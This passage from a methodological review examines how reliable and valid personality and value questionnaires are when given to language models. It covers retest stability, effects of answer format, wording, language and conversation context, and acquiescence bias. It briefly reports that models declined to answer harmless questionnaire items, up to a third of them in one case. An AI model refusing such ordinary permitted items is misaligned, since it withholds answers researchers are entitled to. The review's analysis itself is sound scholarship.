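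The data do not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers state that no model was updated between the two dates, so repeating the test after five days showed little more than repeating it immediately would have. Because there was only one run per date, a single unusual run could produce all of a model's low coefficients on a questionnaire. Results for short scales were also very imprecise. GPT-4o's average score on the three-item political orientation scale had a coefficient of 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.57 to 1.00.

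Some of the zeros may come from answers that hardly changed. Suppose a model answers four items with 5, 5, 5 and 5 on the first date and with 5, 5, 5 and 4 on the second. Three of the four answers match, but both coefficients that Bodroža and colleagues used are 0, because the first answers have no differences between items for the second to reproduce. Four of the seven models had a coefficient of 0 on the four-item altruism scale. When all the answers are identical on both dates, the coefficient is undefined.

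Even recent studies can confound model updates with other changes. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* compared two versions of its instructions, but the researchers ran the first in April 2026 and the second in late June. They acknowledge that model changes between the runs may have contributed to the differences. Running the first version again in June would have separated the two effects.

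### A hundred runs of a model and two tests of a person

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* concludes that models are much less stable than people. Its human sample was 60 adults aged 18 to 30, who took the same questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The paper compares the people's retest correlations with the variances of the models' scores, which are different quantities.

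The published means and variances are, however, enough to calculate a reliability coefficient for the models, with the average variance between runs as the error variance:

| BFI-2 dimension | 60 people, two weeks apart | Four models, one run to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
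| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this measure, the models were more reliable than the people on every dimension except extraversion. This doesn't establish that models are more stable, because the researchers deliberately chose two large models and two small ones, whose very different averages raise the coefficient. With only DeepSeek and GPT-4o, whose agreeableness scores were nearly the same, the coefficient for agreeableness would have been about 0.16. The people also had two weeks between tests, and the models had no equivalent gap.

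The study supports its conclusion by claiming that one person's repeated scores had close to zero variance, but its own correlations contradict this. A retest correlation of 0.764 for agreeableness implies that about 24% of the variance in people's scores came from error. If those scores had an SD of 0.6 on the 5-point scale, one person's score would vary with an SD of 0.6 × √0.236, or 0.29. That equals the SD of the least stable model score on the original questionnaire. A fair comparison of one person with one model would need the actual spread of each person's repeated scores.

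The researchers report that they fixed the random seed, the number from which software generates its sequence of random draws. Starting every run with the same seed should produce nearly identical answers, yet all four models' scores varied. The researchers may have set the seed only once for the whole series, or the setting may have had no effect. In either case, the variances probably reflect ordinary sampling and would differ at another temperature.

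### The same questions in another language

Translating a questionnaire changes every word but keeps the intended questions. Reordering or paraphrasing it within one language can also change the answers. If a model answers differently in two languages, it may be expressing different tendencies in each, or it may understand the task less well in one of them.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave an older Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini-Pro and LLaMA-3.1 under 2,500 settings per model, and judged the reliability satisfactory. The settings differed in features such as the language and the labels and order of the answer options, so they were not 2,500 repeats of the same test. Nearly all the outliers they describe came from Arabic or Chinese versions with numbered options in descending order. They suspected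 that GPT-3.5 had trouble interpreting the options in those languages, and a model that confuses "1" with "5" would appear to have the opposite personality.

The 2026 profiling study tested nine newer models, five times each in Chinese and in English. It used seven questionnaires with a total of 157 items, covering subjects including personality, moral values and social dominance. The researchers kept each provider's default temperature and sent every item as a separate request, so no answer could influence the next one. Most models answered consistently across repeats in the same language. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini were among the most consistent, and Kimi-K2 was less consistent.

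Switching languages had a larger effect than repeating the test. In Chinese, the models generally gave more weight to authority, loyalty and purity and scored higher on dominance and extraversion. They scored lower on fairness, agreeableness and emotional stability. The size of the shift varied by model and was smallest for GPT-5.4. A model's English scores are therefore a poor basis for predicting its exact scores in Chinese, even if the English scores are the same in every run.

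Some of these differences may arise because models answered different items in each language. Across the study, 13.3% of items received no valid answer, usually because the model refused, said that the item didn't apply to it or gave a reply that matched none of the options. Every model left more items unanswered in English than in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% unanswered in English and 6.5% in Chinese. The researchers calculated each score from only the valid answers, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores often came from different sets of items.

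Retrying refusals also hid some inconsistency. When a model gave no valid answer, the software repeated the request up to four more times and kept the first valid reply. A model that declines an item half the time would fail all five attempts in only about 3% of runs (0.5⁵), so the data would show it answering that item in about 97% of runs.

### Whether repetition shows a disposition

Suppose a model gives the same answers to a questionnaire in 100 runs at temperature 0. This shows a disposition in a narrow sense, a tendency to return those answers to that exact text at that temperature. But nearly any language model would do the same, because the software always chooses the token with the highest score. The model answers "agree" 100 times out of 100 whether the probability of "agree" is 51% or 99%. At 51%, a small change to the text could change the answer, and repeating the question at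 temperature 0 would never reveal this.

Repetition at temperature 1 is better evidence than repetition at temperature 0. If a model gives the same answer in 100 independent runs at temperature 1, one can be 95% confident that all other answers together have a probability below about 3%. Feng and colleagues found agreement between runs at temperature 1, but their result still applies only to the text they used.

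Repeated answers can also be used to identify the model that gave them, which is a stronger argument for taking them seriously. In the 2026 profiling study, the researchers trained a classifier on four of the five runs and had it identify the models in the remaining run. It was right 81% to 83% of the time using the answers alone, while guessing among the nine models would be right 11% of the time. Adding the pattern of unanswered items raised its accuracy to about 84%. The answers therefore reflected differences between the models as well as the tendencies that all nine shared.

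However, identifying a model from identical repeats does not show that it differs much from other models. At temperature 0, a classifier could separate two models perfectly if they answered any one item differently, even if both were close to a tie on that item. The models in this study ran at default temperatures, which makes the result more meaningful, but every run still used the same item text.

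The test across languages used different text, so repeated processing of the same text can't explain its results. A classifier trained on English answers identified the model from Chinese answers up to 78% of the time. In the other direction, the figure was up to 73%. Something about how each model answers these questions must have carried over from one language to the other.

Whatever carried over may not be a trait that the questionnaires name. Within one language, a classifier could identify the model 67% to 78% of the time from the pattern of unanswered items alone. A habit of choosing extreme options could also distinguish a model on every questionnaire. High accuracy therefore supports the claim that a model has stable habits in answering questionnaires, but it does not show whether a high agreeableness score reflects agreeableness.

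## Changing the order, the wording and the surrounding conversation

A model that gives the same answer to the same text may still answer differently when the text changes. In ordinary use the text nearly always changes, because people phrase questions in their own words and often ask them in the middle of a conversation about something else. A questionnaire score that holds only for one wording in an otherwise empty conversation is therefore of little use for predicting how the model will behave in ordinary use.

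A changed answer counts against a model only if the change in order, wording or conversation gave it no reason to answer differently. Listing "disagree" before "agree" gives no such reason, nor does a chat about chess before a questionnaire on values, but an instruction to play a villain or a new fact about the case does. Other changes are harder to classify. For example, an earlier answer in the same questionnaire can rightly affect a later one, because a respondent that has just agreed that it is talkative has a reason to deny that it is quiet.

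### The form of the answer options

The smallest changes alter only how the model has to reply, not the question. In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models, most of them small, to answer "yes" or "no" to 693 statements from 39 psychological questionnaires. When they added a single space after the prompt's final colon, Falcon-7B went from always giving a valid answer to never giving one.

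Of the 15 models that could follow the format in Shu and colleagues' study, most kept over 70% of their answers when the instructions offered "no" before "yes". The models did much worse when the researchers reversed the meaning of the statement, which should reverse the answer. Ten of the 15 scored near or below random guessing. A model that says "yes" to everything would fail this second test completely, even though it would keep all its answers in the first.

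In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a Big Five questionnaire. Reversing the order of the answer options changed 62% of the answers on average, while paraphrasing the questions changed only 23%. The researchers then built TRAIT, a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what to do in a particular situation. Swapping the options changed about a third of the answers to its Big Five questions. Most of these models had no more than eight billion parameters, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

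Much larger models also react to the answer format. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 questions from international opinion surveys, all at temperature 0. The study either reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between people's answers in 15 countries, which is about a third of a point on the surveys' four-point answer scale. If each format had the same number of answers, the published formula gives only half the difference between the two averages, so the real shifts may be larger. A claim that a model's opinions resemble those of one country more than another therefore needs support from several answer formats.

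Removing an option can matter even more. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people from different countries, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with two rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when a five-point scale offered "no preference" as the midpoint, it chose that in every comparison.

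Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences largely result from how researchers ask for them, but the two results are compatible. The forced choice measures how the model breaks a tie, which would matter in software that has to rank people and accepts no neutral answer. Adding a neutral option changes the question. The forced choice is therefore evidence of how the model will answer other forced choices, but it doesn't show that the model would state the same preference when free to decline.

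### The order and wording of the questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) collected more than two million answers for *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, with a test framework they call PERSIST. They gave models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item questionnaire on the antisocial traits of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. Each model rated one statement at a time from 1 to 5, with the earlier statements and its ratings still in the conversation. The researchers repeated this with the statements in 250 random orders, at temperature 0, for 23 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Six other models, including two versions of Claude, took part only in a separate test of reasoning.

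For each statement, Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation (SD) of a model's ratings over the 250 question orders. Larger models varied less, but the SD remained above 0.3 even for models with over 400 billion parameters. Only one model of that size, Llama 3.1 405B, was included in the question-order test. The other two, DeepSeek V3 and R1, were run in the reasoning test at a temperature of 0.6, so random sampling added to their SDs.

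An SD of 0.3 on one item is modest, and averaging a trait's items reduces it. But the reduction may be smaller than for independent answers, because one unusual rating early in the conversation may influence many later ones. An average SD of 0.3 across the questionnaire could also come from a few items that vary widely while the rest never change.

The researchers warn that ratings two or three SDs from the mean could appear as sudden shifts in behaviour. With an SD of 0.3, that is a change of 0.6 to 0.9 points, less than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". They took their figures for people from published surveys of average scores and did not retest anyone, so the study can't establish whether a person's ratings of single statements would vary less than a model's.

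Larger models' advantage may come partly from the limits of the scale. Their scores were more favourable, with higher agreeableness and lower psychopathy, and often fell outside the usual human range. A model that usually answers 5 can deviate in only one direction. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling could reduce the spread without making the underlying tendency more stable.

Next they had Qwen3 235B write 100 rewordings of every statement, and two of the researchers checked and improved them. In the 19 models below 50 billion parameters, ratings varied about as much across rewordings as across orders. In the four larger models, ratings varied significantly more across rewordings than across orders (*p* < 0.01).

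This last result is weaker than it looks. Two of the four models are Llama models and two are Qwen models, and one of the Qwen models wrote the rewordings. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on four models also can't give a *p*-value below 0.01, because even if all four change in the same direction, the chance of that happening without any real effect is 2 × (½)⁴, or 12.5%. The test must have used smaller units, probably the 71 statements, which were the units in the paper's persona comparisons. It then supports a claim about these four models on other statements, but not about large models in general. The correlation between size and the extra effect of rewording, which does use models as units, was 0.39 and not significant (*p* = 0.067).

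The measure was the spread across rewordings minus the spread across orders. Large models vary less when the order changes, so they would have a larger difference than small models even if both were equally sensitive to wording. Even a firm result therefore wouldn't show that large models are more sensitive to wording.

Evidence about values is more favourable to large models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, in four languages. They measured how much a model's answers varied across paraphrases of one question, different questions on the same topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when the probabilities of "supports" and "opposes" are the same for every version, and about 0.46 when the model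 switches completely from one answer to the other.

Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent on all four comparisons. The researchers also tested 165 people on paraphrases or on related questions, and the large models were at least as consistent as the people. Across related questions, for example, the average inconsistency was 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.29 for people. However, the calculation is biased in the models' favour. Suppose a person and a model both have a 60% chance of answering "yes" to every version of a question. The model's inconsistency is 0, because the researchers read its probabilities directly. The person has to pick "yes" or "no" each time, and will look inconsistent whenever their answers differ.

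The same feature may help explain why they found that base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions, were generally more consistent than the chat models made from them. If a base model moves from 55% to 45% support, its most likely answer reverses but its inconsistency score barely rises, whereas a chat model that moves from 95% to 5% scores near the maximum.

Averages also hide large differences between topics. Llama 3's inconsistency was about 0.4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights, and people's consistency varied similarly. Moore and colleagues found that models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics, though the gap was small for GPT-4o. Stable answers on an uncontroversial topic such as national parks therefore don't show that a model's answers about euthanasia will be stable.

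### Earlier answers in view

In PERSIST, question order can matter only because the earlier questions and answers stay in the model's context. If each statement has its own session and the temperature is 0, the model gets the same text for that statement regardless of order, so its rating should not change. Shuffling the questions therefore tests how the preceding answers affect the next one.

Tosato and colleagues measured this effect more directly by presenting the reworded statements both in one continuous conversation and in separate sessions. The continuous conversation made larger models' ratings more consistent and smaller models' ratings much less consistent. The grouped comparison again has only four models above 50 billion parameters, but here a correlation across all 23 models supports it (−0.51, *p* = 0.013). Larger models may use their earlier ratings to stay consistent, while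 smaller ones may handle long inputs less well, but the study did not test either explanation.

It is reasonable for an assistant to stay consistent with its earlier answers. But if a large model's first few ratings influence the rest, a questionnaire given in one conversation provides less independent evidence than its length suggests. Giving each item its own session, as in the 2026 profiling study, avoids this.

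### Reasoning, personas and reworded questionnaires

Tosato and colleagues found that, in most comparisons, ratings varied more when Qwen3, DeepSeek or Claude models reasoned before answering, and when GPT-OSS models reasoned more. With more reasoning, most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models also assigned a higher probability to the rating they chose. The researchers suggest that a model writes a different justification on each run and then reaches the conclusion it supports.

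The design can't separate the effect of question order from that of random sampling, because both conditions used a temperature of 0.6. A model that answers directly makes one random draw for a one-digit rating, while a model that reasons may make hundreds before its rating, so the extra spread may come mostly from those draws. Users get the reasoning and its randomness together, so the finding is still a reason to run a reasoning model several times.

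Tosato and colleagues compared a plain assistant with four personas: a Buddhist monk, a teacher, and two profiles based on psychiatric criteria, one antisocial and one with schizophrenia. Ratings varied less for the monk and the teacher than for the assistant, and more for the schizophrenia profile. The antisocial profile had no significant effect on the spread (*p* = 0.26). The researchers nevertheless state in the abstract that "misaligned personas" are more variable, and they suggest that inconsistency could serve as a sign of misalignment. The antisocial profile is the better test of that idea and does not support it. Ratings for the schizophrenia profile may have varied more simply because the model was playing the role, since disorganised thinking is a symptom of schizophrenia.

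The researchers also rewrote the questionnaires to suit a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The rewording did not significantly change the spread of the ratings. Statements that make no literal sense for software are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the instability, although the new versions have not been formally validated.

These results do not establish Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. The study compared sizes, prompts and modes of reasoning, but it did not compare architectures or train a model to be consistent. Several results count against the claim, because larger models of the same family varied less, and a continuous conversation or a different persona reduced the spread without any change to the network. Tosato and colleagues themselves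 attribute the inconsistency to models learning from texts by many different people, which points to the training data. To establish an architectural limit, researchers would have to show that models of this design remain inconsistent even when trained specifically for consistency.

### An unrelated conversation beforehand

Every change so far has been to the questionnaire itself. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, left the questionnaire alone and changed the conversation before it. They tested 21 models from six families, including Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, in four steps:

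1. The researchers told the model to play a character, such as Gandalf from Tolkien's novels, or gave it no role at all.
2. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess.
3. After three messages, the researchers inserted one item from a 40-item Schwartz value questionnaire as the user's next message and recorded the answer.
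4. They returned to the same point in the conversation for each of the other 39 items, so no answer could influence another.

The answers are supposed to depend on the character, not the topic. The researchers used 60 Tolkien characters, or 50 real people in a second version, so they could treat the characters as a population and compare their scores after different conversations.

Rank-order and ipsative stability are both correlations, averaged over all pairs of topics, and here the respondents are characters. Rank-order stability compares characters with each other, so a character who scores higher than another on benevolence after a joke should still do so after a talk about chess. Ipsative stability compares the values within one character, so a character who puts benevolence above tradition after the joke should still do so after the talk about chess.

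One can be high while the other is low. In this invented example, each cell gives a character's scores for benevolence, tradition and power, in that order:

| Character | After a joke | After a talk about chess |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 5.6, 4.0, 2.0 | 5.0, 4.3, 2.3 |
| Frodo | 5.4, 4.4, 1.8 | 5.2, 4.0, 2.2 |
| Saruman | 5.0, 4.2, 2.4 | 5.5, 4.1, 1.9 |

All three characters put benevolence first and power last in both conversations, so ipsative stability is 1. But Gandalf is the most benevolent of the three after the joke and the least benevolent after the chess, and Saruman is the reverse, so rank-order stability for benevolence is −1.

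Kovač and colleagues found a similar gap between the two measures. The table gives the results for some of the most stable models, with figures for people from two long-term studies:

| | Rank-order stability (Tolkien characters) | Ipsative stability (no role) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| The same model at lower numerical precision | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
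| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People, from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People, from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The Llama 2 and Phi models were less stable. Llama 2 70B, for instance, had an ipsative stability of 0.17, though its chat version reached 0.47. Every instruction-tuned or chat model had higher ipsative stability than its base version. Moore and colleagues found that base models were more consistent, but they compared probabilities, whereas Kovač and colleagues compared the order of the values.

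All the models had lower rank-order stability than people, even when playing the 50 real people, where the best result was 0.50. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the models, because people's values had two or eight years to change, while the models were only given a new topic. For the same reason, Mixtral's ipsative stability of 0.84 doesn't show that its priorities are as lasting as a person's.

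Some of the instability may come from chance rather than the topic, because the model generated a new conversation for each topic before the questionnaire. Two separate conversations about chess might also have produced different scores, and the correlation between those scores would show how much of the instability to attribute to the topic.

Rank-order stability here measures how well a model keeps the characters it plays distinct, which matters when simulating a population. Ipsative stability, measured without assigning a role, is more informative about the model's own tendencies, but it doesn't show whether they differ from those of other models.

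Longer conversations made the characters drift towards the same order of values. With Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. Kovač and colleagues suspect that training as an assistant caused the drift. If so, the drift is also evidence of a stable tendency, because the model returned to one profile whatever role it had.

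The topic affected choices as well as questionnaire answers. In one task the characters decided how many of ten coins to give a beggar, and in another they decided whether to keep a lost bag. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for the coins and 0.16 for the bag. More benevolent characters gave more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for the most stable model.

### What later work has found

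Most of these models are now obsolete. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* extends the method to newer models and adds a second questionnaire by Schwartz. Two studies from 2026 test how well recent models maintain a role, and both find that a model can drift even when its questionnaire score is stable.

In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Answers were very steady from one conversation to the next. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs gave the same score. The researchers then repeated the questionnaire after the third, sixth and ninth exchanges of a neutral dialogue. The symptom scores of four of the five models rose as the dialogue went on, which repeating the questionnaire in new conversations would not have shown.

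*Stable Personas* (2026) compares models' questionnaire self-reports about their persona with observers' ratings of how strongly it showed in the conversation. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of models with a high-intensity persona rose by 0.20 points on average, while observers' ratings of the same personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the instructions described the persona. The self-reports may have held up because the instructions remain in the context and the model can answer the questionnaire directly from them.

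Neither study establishes whether models keep their order when the setting changes, which a buyer comparing two products needs to know. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) addresses this by ranking nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. Agreement between the five rankings averaged 0.66 on Kendall's *W*, a measure that is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For five rankings, the average correlation between two of them is (5*W* − 1) ÷ 4, or about 0.58 here. Agreement differed widely between traits, with a *W* of 0.36 for fear and 0.90 for surprise, which correspond to average correlations of about 0.20 and 0.88. The paper concludes that no ranking of the nine models holds in every context.

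*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, objects to this reading on the grounds that the nine models were so alike that small disturbances could reverse their order. The median difference between them was 0.3 percentage points, and their Big Five scores never spanned more than 1.6. In its own tests, scores shifted when the model's decision role changed, but the models at the extremes stayed clearly apart and only those in the middle changed places.

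Such similarity would lower any reliability coefficient, but context still has an effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the model × context interaction accounted for 19.8% of the variance in the average scores, though this figure includes any sampling noise left in the averages. The two papers are compatible if context reorders similar models but not very different ones. If so, a buyer can rely on a large difference between two models measured in one setting, but needs to retest a small difference in the setting where the model will be used.

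### When a different answer is the right one

Researchers don't always agree on which changes should not affect a model's answer. Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters in the role of a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The researchers considered the roles too similar to justify different judgements, yet the models' preferences shifted significantly on three of six cultural dimensions, including whether a letter had a long-term or short-term outlook. But a hiring manager may reasonably care more about an applicant's long-term plans than a career coach does. Changing the rating scale from four points to five or six gives no similar reason for preferences to shift, and it had a much smaller effect on those three dimensions.

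A model can also answer related questions differently without being inconsistent. Moore and colleagues expect support for legal euthanasia and moral approval of it to usually agree, but they note that a person can oppose euthanasia morally and still think it should be legal. Some of the inconsistency on that topic may therefore reflect a distinction that the model draws consistently. Paraphrases are a cleaner test because they are meant to ask the same question. The researchers checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics by hand and found only three that changed the meaning.

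Lee and colleagues' TRAIT test places each description of a personality in five different situations and records whether the model picks an answer typical of someone high or low in the trait. For agreeableness, across eight models, the five answers split three to two in 51.9% of cases and all matched in 11.7%. Coin flips would give 62.5% and 6.3%. These percentages imply that two situations drew opposite answers about 46% of the time, while paraphrasing changed only about 25% of answers to TRAIT's Big Five questions. The situation therefore had an effect beyond that of the wording. This effect may be appropriate, since whether turning down a friend is sensible or unkind can depend on the situation.

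The corresponding figures for narcissism are much closer, at about 19% for a new situation and 17% for a paraphrase of a question about the antisocial traits. The models mostly gave the low-narcissism answer regardless of the situation, which makes narcissism the easier trait to predict in a new one, at least in this test.

A model that answers "3" to everything will pass a test that contains only changes that should not matter. Researchers can detect this by adding changes that should alter the answer, such as the reversed statements that Shu and colleagues used or the characters in the study by Kovač and colleagues. A model that keeps its answer when a statement is paraphrased and reverses it when the statement is negated has responded to the statement's meaning.

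## Consistent answers that do not reflect the trait measured

Many psychological questionnaires include reverse-keyed statements, for which agreement lowers the score. A neuroticism scale, for example, may include both "I worry about things" and the reverse-keyed "I keep my cool". A respondent that agrees with both statements every time gives perfectly stable answers, but they reveal little about its neuroticism.

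Reliability requires only that the differences between scores have a consistent cause. If a teacher prints an arithmetic test in very small type, pupils with good eyesight will outscore pupils with poor eyesight each time, so a retest will rank the class in nearly the same order. The test is reliable, but it isn't valid, because its scores mostly reflect eyesight rather than the arithmetic skill it is supposed to measure.

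A language model's answers can be consistent because of response bias, a tendency to choose one end of a scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says, rather than because of the trait being measured. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, argue that this bias accounts for most of the differences between models' scores.

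### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues describe each answer as a sum:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise

The keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait and the bias belong to the respondent, and the noise differs from item to item. Over many items the noise averages out, which leaves two equations:

forward mean = trait + bias

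reverse mean = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias

A stronger trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, while a stronger bias raises both. The trait is therefore the midpoint plus half the difference between the means (forward minus reverse), and the bias is their average minus the midpoint.

Suppose a model averages 4.0 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse items, before reverse-scoring, on a 5-point scale with a midpoint of 3. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.0 − 3.6) ÷ 2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.0 + 3.6) ÷ 2 − 3 = 0.8. A questionnaire with only the forward items would score the trait at 4.0, and one with only the reverse items would score it at 6 − 3.6 = 2.4. The model would look clearly high on the trait in the first test and clearly low in the second, and repeating either test would give the same misleading score.

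The same equations show whether trait or bias varies more across a group of respondents. If the two are independent, each mean has a variance equal to the trait variance plus the bias variance. The covariance of the two means (how far they rise and fall together) is the bias variance minus the trait variance, because the trait pushes the means in opposite directions and the bias pushes them in the same direction. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

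correlation = (bias variance − trait variance) ÷ (bias variance + trait variance)

Adding 1 to both sides and halving gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

bias share = (1 + correlation) ÷ 2

A correlation of −0.8 means that bias accounts for 10% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.7 means that it accounts for 85%. At a correlation of zero, the trait and bias account for equal shares.

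If trait and bias are related, the sign of the correlation is unaffected, because their covariance cancels out of the covariance of the two means. However, the formula then gives a share too far from 50%. Item noise pulls the share towards 50%, but Meyer and colleagues consider this effect negligible for a questionnaire with at least 24 items of each kind per trait.

### Bias and trait in 56 models

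Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models that developers had trained to follow instructions. Of these, 46 were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten were proprietary. Each model counted as one respondent and answered every item in a new session, at temperature 0 for the reference results. The researchers compared the models with 20,993 people who had taken the same questionnaire. The table gives the correlation between forward and reverse means:

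| Trait | 56 models | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.73 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | 0.81 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | −0.82 |

People who agreed more with the forward items agreed less with the reverse items, as they should if they were responding to the content, whereas models that agreed more with the forward items also agreed more with the reverse ones. Bias accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people, according to the formula.

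Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Excluding them lowers the correlations to 0.55–0.74, which still implies a bias share of roughly 78–87%.

Trouble with the word "not" does not seem to explain this pattern, although most of the small models that Shu and colleagues tested failed to reverse their answers when a statement was reversed. Many reverse-keyed items, such as "I keep my cool", contain no negation. When Meyer and colleagues used only reverse items without negation, no correlation changed by more than 0.08.

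The pattern also does not look like sycophancy, which would bias every model towards agreement, because some of these models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Meyer and colleagues offer no firm explanation for the bias.

The panel consists mainly of small open models, so the percentages are more representative of those models than of the products most people use. The median model had about 7.5 billion parameters. Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between bias size and the logarithm of parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25 and was not significant for any trait.

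The ten proprietary models (three Claude, three GPT-5.4, two Qwen, one Gemini and one Grok) did better. Their typical bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse means were still positively correlated, but less strongly than in the open models. With ten models, even a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to 0.86, so Meyer and colleagues treat this group's results as descriptive.

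They also compare the models with an "average human", whose bias across 14 personality and risk measures was 0.09, against a mean of 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones. But averaging thousands of people cancels out their opposing biases towards agreement and disagreement, so the "average human" is less biased than most actual people. The median person is a fairer comparison, and on two of the five traits the proprietary models are no more biased than that person.

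### Why biased answers can look consistent

Researchers often judge a questionnaire by its internal consistency, commonly with Cronbach's alpha. If every item is forward-keyed, a respondent who tends to agree whatever the item says scores high on all of them, and answers to the items correlate as they would if the items measured a common trait.

Reverse-keyed items prevent a bias towards agreement from looking like consistency. Before calculating a score, researchers recode these items, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2. The bias then raises scores on the forward items and lowers them on the recoded ones, which reduces the average correlation between items.

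For example, suppose that bias accounts for 85% of the systematic variance between models and the trait for 15%, with enough noise that two forward items correlate at 0.61. A forward item and a recoded reverse item will correlate at about −0.43. Ten forward items have an alpha of 0.94, but five forward and five recoded reverse items have an alpha of only 0.26, even though the models and their habits are the same.

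Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait or facet. Five came from the Big Five questionnaire and 24 from a set of risk-preference measures that 1,507 people had also completed. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items in the models' answers was 0.61, and alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero.

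Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the models' apparent consistency (95% confidence interval −0.98 to −0.90). For people, the correlation was −0.41. The interval for the models is probably too narrow, because it treats the instruments as independent when 21 are subscales of five questionnaires. But the correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in ten variations of the procedure, including reversing the answer options and keeping earlier items in view. It was also nearly the same for models above and below the median size.

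A long questionnaire can be reliable even when it is fully balanced, contrary to Meyer and colleagues' conclusion that reliability vanishes on such instruments. In the example above, a scale of 30 forward and 30 reverse items would have an alpha of about 0.84, although the average correlation between its items would be only 0.08. The bias cancels out of a balanced total, and 60 items are enough to average away most of the noise. A trait that accounts for only a small part of the variance in single answers can therefore still be measured, provided that the bias affects both kinds of item equally.

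#### The same problem in choices between gambles

In behavioural tasks, too, a bias can be mistaken for a trait. Suppose option A gives 50 points for certain and option B gives 120 points half the time. A model that chooses B may be risk-seeking, or it may tend to choose whichever option is labelled B. Swapping the labels separates these explanations, because only a risk-seeking model will then switch to A.

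Meyer and colleagues report that the three tasks of this general kind among the 29 instruments followed the same pattern as the questionnaires. On one balanced task, alpha fell to −0.52. A negative alpha means that the recoded items tend to correlate negatively with each other, which a preference for one label would produce.

Three tasks are weak evidence for a conclusion about behavioural measures in general. In one of them, the position of the risky option depended on whether the gamble involved gains or losses, so a model that takes risks to avoid losses but plays safe with gains could have seemed to prefer one position. The result is still a good reason to randomise labels in any test that asks a model to choose between options.

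### The case that personality tests do work

*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, Nature Machine Intelligence, 2025) reaches the much more favourable conclusion that personality tests give reliable and valid measurements of language models under some prompts. Cambridge Judge Business School's announcement, *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits*, calls this the first scientifically validated personality test framework for chatbots and says that it covers 18 models. Meyer and colleagues cite the study among those whose reliability coefficients need re-evaluating with balanced items.

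The two studies differ in what counts as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues tested each model once, in its default state. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) places the study by Serapio-García and colleagues among those that treat models as simulators of people or personas. The respondents in such research are the characters a model plays, as in the study by Kovač and colleagues.

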